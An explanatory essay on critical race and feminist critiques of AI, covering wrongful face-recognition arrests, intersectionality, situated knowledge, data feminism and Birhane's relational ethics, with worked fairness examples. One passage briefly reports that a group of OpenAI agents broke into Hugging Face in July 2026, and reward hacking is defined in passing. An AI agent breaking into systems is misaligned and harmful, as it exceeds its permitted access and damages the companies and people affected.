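# Critical race and feminist critiques of AI, and whether harms to marginalised communities are central to AI safety

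## What is the dispute about?

Critical race and feminist critics of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that companies and states build and use AI in ways that reproduce existing hierarchies of race, gender and colonial history. These scholars work in law, sociology, philosophy and computer science. Many of them also object to how the field of AI safety defines its scope. If police jail an innocent man because face recognition software picked out his photograph, these critics count the arrest as a failure of AI safety. Many researchers in that field would agree that the man suffered a serious wrong, but they use the term mainly for preventing catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping somebody build a biological weapon.

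### A false match in Detroit

Robert Williams's arrest in January 2020 was the first of this kind to become public. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that represented Williams, gives his side's account. In 2018 a shoplifter took several watches from a store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose face recognition search returned Williams's expired driver's licence photo as a possible match. Detroit officers put that photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the store that day and knew of the theft only from the same poor footage. A detective applied for a warrant and left out the facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak the evidence was. Officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young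 daughters, and held him for thirty hours.

Williams is Black, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit* notes. The other two people Detroit police arrested after a false match are also Black, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026).

The software returned the wrong face, and the police did not check the result against independent evidence. The June 2024 settlement addresses the second failure. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city paid Williams $300,000. Under the terms the ACLU lists, police must back up a match with independent evidence before arresting anyone, and officers must learn that the technology misidentifies people of colour more often. The city also agreed to an audit of every case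 since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. None of these terms concerns the software's accuracy.

Detroit police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, down from 100 in 2023. All nine were for Black males, according to Biometric Update. Nine searches are too few to prove much, and officers can only search for people a camera recorded. Still, a critic could fairly say that the new rules reduced the risk but the same group still bears it.

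There have been other cases like Williams's. By June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people whom police had arrested since 2019 after a bad match, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). One was Jalil Richardson, who spent 86 days in jail over the sale of a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. He lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work at the time. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was, again, a photo line-up.

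In a lawsuit for another man arrested in Florida, the ACLU explained why that step is worth so little. A false match resembles the real offender because the software searches for similar faces. Police then fill the line-up with people who look like the match rather than the offender. A witness who picks the face closest to the one they remember will therefore tend to pick the innocent man. The complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), accuses police of letting the software "stand in for an investigation".

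ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit go ahead and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the police department's own policy already treated a match only as a lead.

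Hardly anyone in the wider dispute defends these arrests. People argue over the word "safety" because its definition determines how companies' safety teams and governments' safety institutes use their resources. Someone who wants the narrow meaning can point out that Williams could go to court, which nobody could do after a catastrophe. A critic can answer that officials used an unreliable system on a man who had no say in it, and that most people would expect a field called AI safety to prevent this.

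### Two senses of safety

In the broad sense, AI safety is work to prevent any harm from AI systems, whoever suffers it. In the narrow sense, it is work to prevent catastrophe, and above all to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the narrow field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people could end badly for everyone. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into five engineering problems. One is reward hacking, where a system scores well on its target without doing what its designers wanted. Another is robustness to distributional shift, or keeping a system reliable on inputs unlike those it learned from.

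AI ethics is the research community that studies discrimination, loss of privacy, labour and accountability in AI systems, mostly in those already in use. Its members tend to take a sociotechnical view, which treats a system as the technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it. On that view, the system that failed in Detroit included the line-up, the warrant application and (as Williams's lawyers argued) the lack of any police policy on face recognition when officers ran the search.

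Much of this work concerns marginalised communities, meaning groups with less power and protection because of race, gender, class, disability, sexuality, nationality or colonial history. Findings about Black men in Detroit may not hold for disabled people who apply for benefits, or for workers in Kenya who label data, so it matters which group a study looked at.

According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame social arrangements that the software encodes and amplifies. This contrast is a useful first approximation, but the Detroit case fits both descriptions. A blurry still from a shop camera is unlike a licence photo, and an engineer who works on distributional shift would recognise the problem. So the type of technical fault does not determine the border between the fields, which seems to depend on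 judgements about which harms are large enough, or neglected enough, to need a field of their own.

### How a model learns, and where errors enter

Most of the systems in this dispute are models, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. Developers collect a dataset, such as millions of labelled photographs, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers so that the model's outputs fit the examples better. They then test the model on examples they held back and calculate its error rate, the share of those examples it gets wrong. After that, a police force, a hospital or a bank deploys the model, using it on people who appeared in neither the training nor the test examples.

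A low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a test set holds 900 light-skinned faces and 100 dark-skinned ones, and the model errs on 1% of the first group and 20% of the second. That makes 9 mistakes and 20 mistakes, or 2.9% overall. Developers who never split the figure by group will not see the difference.

Problems can also start with the choice of what to predict. Developers can rarely measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as health spending for health need. If hospitals spend less on one group than on another that is equally sick, even a model that predicts spending perfectly will rate the first group as healthier than it is, and more data of the same kind will not fix this.

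Face search software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares the lists and returns the closest faces on file. If the offender is not on file, the closest face belongs to somebody else. Reason reports that the software in Jacksonville flagged Richardson as an 85 percent match. Scores of this kind generally measure how alike two images are, but a detective could easily read this one as an 85 percent chance of guilt.

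Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of text across a large part of the public internet. They therefore learn from whatever that text contains about women, Muslims or disabled people. Developers then adjust the models, often using people's ratings of their answers.

### From 2018 to 2026

Research on bias in AI began before 2018 but gained wide attention that year, when the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that the programs made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

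Gebru joined Google in the same year and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and five co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper described the risks of ever larger language models, including their energy use, the prejudice in their output and their usefulness for spreading disinformation. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of all Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and what they had said, and wrote that if Google refused to tell her, she would discuss a last working day.

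In December 2020 Google ended Gebru's employment immediately, saying it was accepting her resignation. Gebru maintains that she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said she had submitted the paper without waiting for internal review, and that it ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use. Roughly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed a letter of protest. A year later Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the effects of AI on marginalised groups, with a focus on Africa and African immigrants in the United States.

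In 2023 existential risk from AI became a mainstream political issue. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru and her co-authors replied that the letter overlooked harms that AI was already causing. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

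In 2025, the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to slow down together. After that summer it became harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation, though a break-in by software falls far short of human extinction.

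On 30 September the Right Livelihood foundation, whose prize the press often calls the Alternative Nobel, named Gebru as one of four laureates. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honours her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and lists unchecked AI development beside authoritarian rule and patriarchal violence. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Alternativer Nobelpreis 2026 an Frauen aus Pakistan, Afrika, Georgien, USA* (2026) quotes the foundation on her work about the damage AI systems already do to marginalised groups in their daily lives. The foundation also takes her side on how she left Google. BOL News' *Pakistani human rights lawyer wins ‘Alternative Nobel’ award* (2026) summarises the foundation's account, in which Google fired her after she refused to retract the paper or remove her name without certain guarantees.

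### Who is arguing with whom

The critics include Gebru and Buolamwini, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, and Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who developed the idea of data colonialism. Rights organisations such as the ACLU bring many of the court cases but mostly stay out of the dispute over terms. The other side includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the two non-profits behind the 2023 statements and many safety researchers at AI companies. Roytburg and Miller stress the influence of effective altruism on this side. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and treats reducing existential risk as a moral priority.

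Critics of the narrow field argue that focusing on existential risk takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms, which is known as the distraction argument. Some engineers complain that it is seldom clear from a call for "justice" what they should change in a model, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Roytburg and Miller belong to a third group, which wants to join the two fields. They address their paper to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name reflects that aim.

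They also tried to measure the gap between safety and ethics research. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 on ethics or on safety in the narrow sense, first by keyword and then by filtering with a language model. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They found that 83.1% of co-author links are within one field, and that 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had work in both fields.

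The study counts a paper and its authors as mixed if the paper has even one keyword from the other list, so 51% surely overstates how many people work seriously on both kinds of harm. The 83.1% figure is higher than the study's separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%), so it presumably depends on how the calculation treats the mixed half of the sample. Conference proceedings also leave out books, law reviews and most journals, where a good deal of critical race and feminist writing on AI appears. Researchers most likely form two clusters, with a fair number of people in between.

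Opinions on policy do not divide neatly either. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the 2023 pause as common ground, but this overstates the agreement, given how Gebru and her co-authors answered the letter proposing it. Gebru does want limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems. She opposes giant data centres and considers the attempt to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any mental task, unsafe in itself. Yudkowsky also wants that attempt to stop, but because he expects it to kill everyone, whereas Gebru traces it to eugenics and to the concentration of power in a few companies. Several of those companies employ large safety teams and are still trying to build artificial general intelligence.

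## What do critical race theory and feminist theory say about AI?

Most of the ideas critics apply to AI are older than the systems they criticise. Critical race theory, which treats racism as built into institutions and not only as individual prejudice, grew out of US legal scholarship in the 1970s and 1980s. During the same decades, feminist philosophers and historians debated what scientists mean by objectivity. Both groups asked whose experience counts as normal, and scholars such as Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin later asked the same question of people who build software.

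### Intersectionality

In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and four other Black women sued General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it later laid off workers by seniority, every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. The court found no sex discrimination, because General Motors had been hiring women, all of them white, for years before 1964. It also dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join another race discrimination lawsuit against the company. It would not let them combine the two claims because it feared that doing so would create a "super-remedy".

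The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) used this case in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* to introduce intersectionality, the claim that race, gender and other positions combine to produce harms that people miss when they consider each one separately. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a Black woman can be hit by a car from any direction, or by several at once, but the courts would send an ambulance only after she had identified the driver. Crenshaw later wrote in *Why intersectionality can’t wait* that, according to the plaintiffs, General Motors reserved the jobs open to Black people for men and the jobs open to women for whites.

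In a second case in the 1989 paper, the court made the opposite mistake. A Black woman named Moore sued Hughes Helicopter over promotions, and the court refused to let her represent all the women there because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She could therefore use only the figures for Black women, not those for all women, even though men held 98.2% of the highest-level jobs in 1979. Black women were two promotions short of their expected share of supervisors, and the court would not infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. So Black women could lose because a court grouped them with white women or because it thought them too different.

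### A four-group example

Software testers can repeat the General Motors court's mistake without getting any of their sums wrong. Suppose a company tests a model on 400 people, 100 in each of four groups, and gets these error rates:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| White | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A tester who compares Black people with white people finds a 10% error rate for both groups, and comparing women with men gives the same result. But the model fails 20% of Black women and no white women, which a tester will notice only by splitting the results by race and gender together. Real errors rarely cancel out this neatly, but even partial cancelling can make a large gap look small, which is why *Gender Shades* reported results for darker-skinned women separately.

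White men fare as badly as Black women here, and Crenshaw discusses a nearly identical case in a footnote. A white man who sues for "reverse discrimination" cannot prove race discrimination if his employer treats white women well, or sex discrimination if it treats Black men well. He needs to combine the two claims, as DeGraffenreid did, but Crenshaw had found no court that rejected such a man's case for combining them.

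Splitting people into finer groups, however, leaves fewer people in each. Six yes-or-no attributes produce 64 groups, so a test set of 640 people would have an average of ten people per group. A model whose true error rate for a group is 20% will make no mistakes on ten people about one time in nine. Like Moore, an auditor with so few cases cannot show a disparity that may well exist.

The table also gives no reason to worry more about one of the groups with a 20% error rate than about the other. Critics look for a reason in theories of power, especially that of the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins. Her "matrix of domination" describes how oppression works in four domains: structural (laws and institutions), disciplinary (the routines officials use to run them), hegemonic (the ideas that make oppression seem natural) and interpersonal (how people treat each other). *Apolitical Intelligence?*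 (2023) applies the matrix to an AI system and gives the example of unequal access to health care, which has several causes, of which racist policies are only one.

In Robert Williams's case, the lack of a police policy would belong to the structural domain, the careless line-up to the disciplinary domain, and a detective's faith in software to the hegemonic domain. Improving the face matching would leave most of these problems in place.

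### Race as a social structure

Before a tester can compare a program's error rates across races, someone has to decide each person's race. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The resulting argument shaped the field of algorithmic fairness, in which researchers try to define and reduce unequal treatment by software. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) report that they asked one of the journalists how the Florida county that the data came from had classified defendants by race, and he did not know.

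Hanna and colleagues describe race as a relation between groups which states and other institutions have made and remade for their own purposes. Until 1960, for instance, US census interviewers decided a person's race; after that, people chose for themselves. Hanna and colleagues therefore object to treating race as a fixed attribute, like a blood type, that a dataset records. Race is socially constructed in this sense but still real, just as money is a social construction and people go hungry without it.

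"Race" in a dataset may therefore mean several things: how a person identifies, which box they tick on a form, what race strangers think they are, what race they believe strangers think they are, or the colour of their skin. The right measure depends on what is being studied. The race an officer perceives matters for racial profiling, while self-identification is better for studying how people vote. Hanna and colleagues also cite evidence that people who grow richer may describe themselves as lighter in surveys, and that people who lose a job or go to prison may describe themselves as darker. If so, a study of race and imprisonment partly measures how prison changes the way people describe their race.

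Hanna and colleagues also criticise group fairness, which means equalising some statistic across groups. One version, demographic parity, requires a model to give favourable predictions to each group at the same rate. Equality of odds requires each group to have the same rates of false positives and false negatives. Calibration requires that people with the same score reoffend (or repay, or fall ill) at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. These formulas work the same if you swap the names of the groups. Hanna and colleagues think this makes them a poor guide to justice when one group has historically been placed above the other.

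Hanna and colleagues do not want to abolish racial categories, however. Benthall and Haynes had proposed letting an algorithm find "race-like" groups based on residential segregation. Hanna and colleagues reply that people would still read such groups as race, and that a measure based on housing may not suit a study of courts or hiring. They would prefer that researchers use several measures of race and explain each choice. This is more work, but the care seems justified when the measurement will determine whether a system counts as fair.

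### Situated knowledge

Hanna and colleagues repeatedly ask who does the classifying, a question strongly influenced by the historian of science Donna Haraway. In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Haraway attacked what she called "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". She argued that every observer has a body, a place and instruments that show some things and hide others, and that scientists who write as if they had no position cannot take responsibility for its effects.

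In the same essay, Haraway rejects relativism, the view that every account is as good as any other, though readers sometimes attribute it to her. She calls it another god trick, because a person who claims to see equally well from everywhere also avoids answering for their own position. She wants better accounts of a real world, and thinks people get them by stating their position and comparing it with others. She expects people at the bottom of a hierarchy to have "a decent chance" of seeing through the powerful. But she says that their standpoints are not "innocent", that others should examine them critically, and that being a woman or a colonised person does not by itself produce knowledge.

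Haraway's critique applies most obviously to AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with approved answers. Some people choose the questions, and others, often low-paid workers following instructions, supply the answers. An engineer who took this critique seriously would record who these people were and look for testers with some reason to notice a failure.

*Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) gives two examples of what such testers can see. Buolamwini used her own face to show how badly face analysis software worked on dark skin. Teams led by Black women were the first to document misogyny, racism and pornography in LAION, a collection of image datasets. Klein and D'Ignazio say LAION's makers took note only when white researchers at Stanford replicated the work. Their account omits that the Stanford team also reported suspected child sexual abuse images, which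 are illegal to hold. The case is still good evidence that the earlier teams were right, but it is weaker evidence of why the makers were slow to act.

### Search engines and the New Jim Code

In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble applied Black feminist thought to Google Search. When she searched for "black girls" in 2011, the top results were pornography. Noble argued that Google is an advertising business that its users mistake for a library. It ranks pages by popularity and commercial value, so groups that are small or poor have little control over how it presents them, even when somebody searches for them by name.

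Google later changed those results, but Noble objected that a private company had decided alone what to show, both before and after the change. She called for regulation and publicly funded alternatives. Her searches show that a ranking can degrade a group while following its ordinary rules, with no racist engineer involved, though they cannot establish how often such results occurred.

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin coined the term "the New Jim Code" in *Race After Technology* (2019). It recalls the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South and Michelle Alexander's book on mass imprisonment, *The New Jim Crow*. The term refers to new technologies that reproduce existing inequities but are promoted and perceived as more objective or progressive than what came before. One of her examples is a 2016 beauty contest judged by algorithms, which was advertised as impartial but whose winners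 were nearly all white.

Benjamin builds on Noble's work by examining technologies that are meant to help people. Reformers promote electronic ankle monitors as a humane alternative to jail, and for many people they probably are, but they also extend surveillance into the wearer's home. A test for bias would not detect this, because a monitor can track everyone with equal accuracy. Benjamin also thinks technology's reputation for neutrality is itself harmful, because a defendant can accuse a judge of prejudice but is less likely to know how to challenge an algorithm's score.

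### Data Feminism

Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein tried to turn these ideas into practical rules in *Data Feminism* (2020). They define data feminism as a way of thinking about data informed "by direct experience, by a commitment to action, and by intersectional feminist thought" (quoted in *Situated Data, Situated Systems*, 2020). Their seven principles are to examine power, challenge power, rethink binaries and hierarchies, elevate emotion and embodiment, embrace pluralism, consider context, and make labour visible.

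Examining power includes asking which data nobody collects. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a literature review, recounts the book's example that data on pregnancy is plentiful because companies profit from it, while data on mothers' deaths is scarce because it makes them no money. Collecting more data is not always the remedy. D'Ignazio and Klein describe a "paradox of exposure", in which the people who would gain most from being counted are also the people it most endangers.

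In their 2024 paper, Klein and D'Ignazio adapt the principles to AI and add two more, on environmental impact and consent. They pay far more attention to money than before, because companies now control most of the research. Tenant-screening programs, for example, rate applicants on eviction, arrest and credit records, which are often inaccurate and reflect a housing market long divided by race. Klein and D'Ignazio point out that a landlord can learn almost everything about a tenant, while the tenant has no tool for finding out how often the landlord evicts people unfairly, and they would build one.

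Klein and D'Ignazio also call predictive and generative AI "status quo machines", because models learn from past data and favour probable outputs. This claim is too sweeping, since developers deliberately train chatbots not to reproduce much of what internet text contains, and Klein and D'Ignazio themselves describe a project that used algorithms to compare ways of closing the wealth gap between Black and white American families. The claim fits tenant-screening scores much better, because they predict that people will keep behaving as their records suggest.

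### Wynter's account of "Man"

The Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter argues in *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003) that one kind of person, the Western bourgeois "Man", has come to stand for humanity as a whole. She calls this "overrepresentation".

Wynter's history begins in medieval Europe, where the Church defined a proper human being as a Christian, in contrast to heretics and infidels. Renaissance thinkers replaced the Christian with a rational citizen of the state, whom she calls Man1. Europeans, who were then conquering the Americas and enslaving Africans, cast both peoples as his irrational opposite. The Spanish scholar Sepúlveda claimed that Indigenous Americans differed from Spaniards almost as much as monkeys differ from men. In the nineteenth century, a biological version, Man2, replaced Man1, and Europeans placed people of Black African descent at the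 bottom of a supposed order of evolution.

Wynter credits this change with making the physical and biological sciences possible, but she objects that institutions still pursue the well-being of Man as if it were the well-being of everyone.

Computer scientists often talk about human-level performance, human values and benefits to humanity. A reader of Wynter will ask which humans they mean. If a company tunes a chatbot to "human preferences" by asking a few thousand people in rich countries, the embarrassing answer is those few thousand people. It is harder to say how far Wynter's history of the concept counts against people who use "human" to mean everybody. A concept can have an ugly origin and still serve people its inventors despised, as abolitionists and anti-colonial movements showed when they demanded human rights.

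### Where the theories part from bias correction

Critical race and feminist theorists ask who set an AI model's task and whether anyone should carry it out, whereas engineers correcting bias usually take the task as given and try to make the model perform it equally well across groups.

Predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast where crime will occur, illustrates the difference. Hanna and colleagues cite a survey of thirteen US jurisdictions by Rashida Richardson and others. In nine of them, the software used data that police had produced while under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. The problem with using such data is clear without breaking down the model's errors by race. Hanna and colleagues also quote J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who thinks arguments over how an algorithm sorts defendants miss the prior question of whether to put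 human beings in cages at all.

On this view, better accuracy can make matters worse. If face search were perfect, police would not have jailed Williams, but they could follow a protester more easily. Klein and D'Ignazio reject programs that guess gender from a face for a different reason. They hold that gender is not a fixed property that software could detect, so no error rate would make such a program acceptable.

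Many engineers would agree that some systems should not exist, but there is disagreement over whose job it is to say so. A fairness researcher can reasonably argue that if a hospital is going to use a risk score anyway, patients are better off with a less biased one. That can be true even if, as critics worry, the improved score also helps the hospital avoid the question of whether to use one at all.

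### Are the theories testable, usable and exportable?

A sceptic may complain that these theories are hard to falsify, because their proponents can call it racism when software fails on Black faces and surveillance when it works on them. The complaint has some force against the broadest claims, such as Wynter's view that struggles over race, class, gender and global warming are all facets of one conflict between Man and the human. It is hard to imagine evidence that would count against that view.

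Narrower claims drawn from the same theories are ordinary hypotheses that can be tested. Anyone with the hiring records could check what Crenshaw wrote about General Motors, and the four-group table could have shown no difference between the groups. Silva and Oduro (2026) used Wynter's theory to test safety research in *Whose Safety?* and stated in advance which results would contradict them. Haraway says that others should examine the standpoint of the oppressed critically, which rules out the easiest way for her allies to shield their claims from evidence. Whether anyone should build a given system is a moral question, which data can inform but not settle.

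Engineers also complain that they cannot build anything from a call to "challenge power", but some papers have tried to turn such ideas into practical methods. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* adapts the seven principles into steps for language researchers to take before, during and after documenting a dataset. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes data-labelling workshops that drew on three of the principles, and *AI for Abolition?* (2025) proposes a method for checking whether language models share the values of a particular community.

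The best example is a classifier that finds news reports of feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls. D'Ignazio built it with activists across the Americas who record these killings. The activists refused to automate the rest of the process, partly because no single definition of feminicide held everywhere, and partly because they regarded reading about each woman as a way of honouring her. According to Klein and D'Ignazio, human rights groups around the world have adopted the tool.

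However, it is a small tool with a known group of users. Klein and D'Ignazio concede that the method is harder to apply to large language models, because only organisations with huge amounts of data and computing power can train one, and most of the important choices come before any outsider sees it. They also warn that participation can be tokenistic or come too late to change anything. The engineering objection therefore remains serious for the largest systems, though it fails for small ones.

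The last complaint is that critics export American categories. An auditor in India who sorted people into the five groups that the US government standardised in 1977 would learn nothing about caste. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that racial schemes differ by country and that this makes international comparison difficult. They advise working out which categories matter for the place and harm in question, and an Indian auditor could follow that advice by starting with caste.

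Some of the theory has roots outside the United States. Wynter starts from the Spanish conquest of the Caribbean, and activists in several countries shaped the feminicide project. But Wynter also puts people of African descent at the bottom of a single worldwide order, which fits some places better than others. Caste in India, for example, is much older than European colonialism, so a theory of how Europeans invented race cannot explain where caste came from.

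## What is Abeba Birhane's relational ethics?

Abeba Birhane's relational ethics of AI draws partly on African philosophy. She judges a system by its effects on relations between people and starts from those it harms most. In the short workshop paper *Algorithmic Injustices*, Birhane and Cummins (2019) made four demands of people who build algorithms. Birhane (2021) added the philosophy behind them in *Algorithmic injustice*, where she told readers not to expect a list of solutions and complained that data scientists tend to ignore criticism that comes without one.

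### The quarrel with rationalism

Birhane objects to an old view of knowledge, in which a detached observer reasons about a world of separate things. She traces it from Plato to Descartes, who rejected everything he could doubt, including his senses and emotions, in search of certainty. Newton then described bodies whose future positions follow from their present ones. Birhane accepts that this approach worked for the physical world but thinks it worked poorly for people, who change through their dealings with each other.

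She also argues that the prestige of Thomas Bayes, who devised a rule in the eighteenth century for revising beliefs in light of evidence, makes statistical prediction look neutral. She cites the science writer John Horgan's warning that people who never look for other explanations of their evidence will find that it confirms what they already believed. In her view, data scientists have inherited this whole outlook, and they detach data from the people who produced it, leave themselves out of the account and treat ethics as somebody else's job.

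This history is very compressed. Descartes wanted certainty, whereas statisticians work with uncertainty, and Bayes's rule is one of their main tools for handling it. But Birhane's main point doesn't depend on most of the history. She argues, much as Haraway does, that whoever decides what a dataset records, and what to discard when cleaning it, also sees the world from a particular position.

### Where the alternative comes from

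Birhane challenges rationalism by drawing on several traditions that treat people as connected from the start. She borrows Patricia Hill Collins's distinction between knowledge, or "book learning", and wisdom, which people gain from experience. Collins thinks knowledge is enough for the powerful, but people under their power need wisdom to survive.

Ubuntu, a philosophy and way of life from sub-Saharan Africa, holds that a person becomes a person through other people. Birhane quotes the philosopher John Mbiti's summary: "I am because we are, and since we are, therefore I am".

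Birhane draws on enactive cognitive science, a branch of her own discipline. Its proponents think that minds arise from a living body's interactions with its surroundings, rather than from a brain manipulating symbols on its own. One of them, Hanne De Jaegher, compares knowing people to loving them, because both happen between particular individuals and change them. De Jaegher and two co-authors write that living bodies have "more in common with hurricanes than with statues". If that is right, a record of what someone did last year is an unreliable guide to who they are now.

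None of this strictly implies that ethics should start from the people a system harms most. Someone could agree with Mbiti about persons and still want whatever is best for the majority. Birhane's conclusion also requires the moral premise that the worst-off come first and the claim that people who suffer an injustice are better placed to recognise it. Both come more from Black feminism than from ubuntu or cognitive science.

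### The four demands in a welfare office

To illustrate these demands, suppose a city pays benefits to 10,000 people, 2% of whom commit fraud. The welfare office buys a model, trained on the office's past investigations, that gives every claimant a risk score. The office stops payments to anyone above a cut-off while an investigator checks their file.

**Birhane starts from the people most harmed.** To assess a model that detects benefit fraud, she would first ask an honest claimant whose money stopped how it affected her ability to pay the rent. A manager would probably first ask how much fraud the model catches. Birhane wants the testimony of people like this claimant to shape the decision about whether to build the tool at all. This goes further than ordinary user research, which she says often neglects people at the margins and avoids the subject of power. Power matters here because benefit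 claimants, unlike shoppers, can't switch to another provider.

**Understanding should come before prediction.** Birhane and Cummins argue, using the example of prisons, that researchers who look for patterns in crime to predict more of it should first ask why the patterns exist. In the welfare office, the model might learn that people with irregular earnings commit more fraud. That may be true, or the form may confuse people whose hours change every week, and past investigators may have recorded these people's mistakes as fraud. In that case, a better form would do more good than a better model. Investigators may also have visited poor districts more often and so found more fraud there.

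**Birhane proposes treating algorithms as makers of social order.** She argues that when an institution sorts people into categories, it makes some ways of living look normal and others deviant. Once the office has a "high risk" category, caseworkers may read the files in it with more suspicion. Claimants may turn down a few hours' work because a change in income raises their score, or stop claiming altogether. Investigators will also find more fraud among the people they check most, and the office will train next year's model on the results.

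**Birhane treats bias and fairness as moving targets.** A benefits agency might once have assumed that a woman with a regular male visitor was living on his money, and later come to see that assumption as sexist. Birhane would therefore want the agency to keep its definitions of fraud and fairness open to revision, and to involve claimants in revising them. She says this is "not a call to relativism", only an objection to final answers. To support that claim, she needs a way to tell improvements from other changes. The most likely candidate is her insistence that ethics should improve the material conditions of the people worst affected.

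The 2021 paper instead puts the first of these demands under a broader principle, that it matters who does the knowing, because privileged groups dominate computing and tend to miss injustices that do not affect them.

### What a fairness metric would recommend

Suppose 2,000 of the claimants are lone parents, and that the model catches three-quarters of the fraudsters in every group, 150 people in all. It also flags 10% of honest lone parents and 5% of other honest claimants. An engineer who checks for equality of odds would reject it, and so would Birhane. The engineer then produces a corrected version, which catches the same 150 people:

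| Honest claimants whose payments stop | Lone parents | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 196 (10%) | 392 (5%) | 588 |
| Corrected version | 118 (6%) | 470 (6%) | 588 |

The corrected version passes because the error rates are now equal, so on the metric alone the office can go ahead. But it will still stop payments to 588 honest people, about four in five of everyone it flags. Birhane would ask whether a supposedly unbiased tool is punishing people anyway. She would probably want the office to keep paying claimants during the check, or to drop the tool.

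The two approaches can also disagree when a model fails a fairness metric. The office might use a similar model to find people who have not claimed money they are legally entitled to, and the model might pick out lone parents twice as often as others. This would fail demographic parity, yet Birhane could welcome it if lone parents are poorer and the extra attention brings them money. *Not all biases are bad*, a paper on machine learning in radiology, supports both judgements. It argues that an algorithm can be unjust without any technical bias if its purpose undermines patients' equal dignity, and that a bias can be harmless or even helpful if it makes things more equitable.

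Fairness metrics do have the advantage that outsiders, including courts, can check them. Any office that checks people will wrongly flag some honest ones, and Birhane gives no figure for how many it may flag in order to catch 150 fraudsters. She accepts that technical corrections can be part of the remedy. Her approach conflicts most with fairness metrics when officials treat a passed test as permission to proceed.

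*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues against imposing an egalitarian account of bias on everyone. In its main example, a bank's algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority, but the gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. The minority does worse on those measures because of discrimination elsewhere. Some people would call the algorithm biased and others would call it accurate. A welfare office also serves citizens who disagree about justice, so it may lack the authority to adopt Birhane's view. But officials who install the model as sold are acting on somebody's view of justice too.

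### Her criticism of AI ethics

Birhane also criticises AI ethics, even though the field focuses on discrimination. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) found that much of the field's research discusses the people AI harms only superficially. They collected all 535 papers from its two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, between 2018 and 2021, and analysed 526 of them. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, and conclusion or discussion, and recorded whether it dealt with real applications or people, how seriously it took unequal harm, and whether it named the groups affected.

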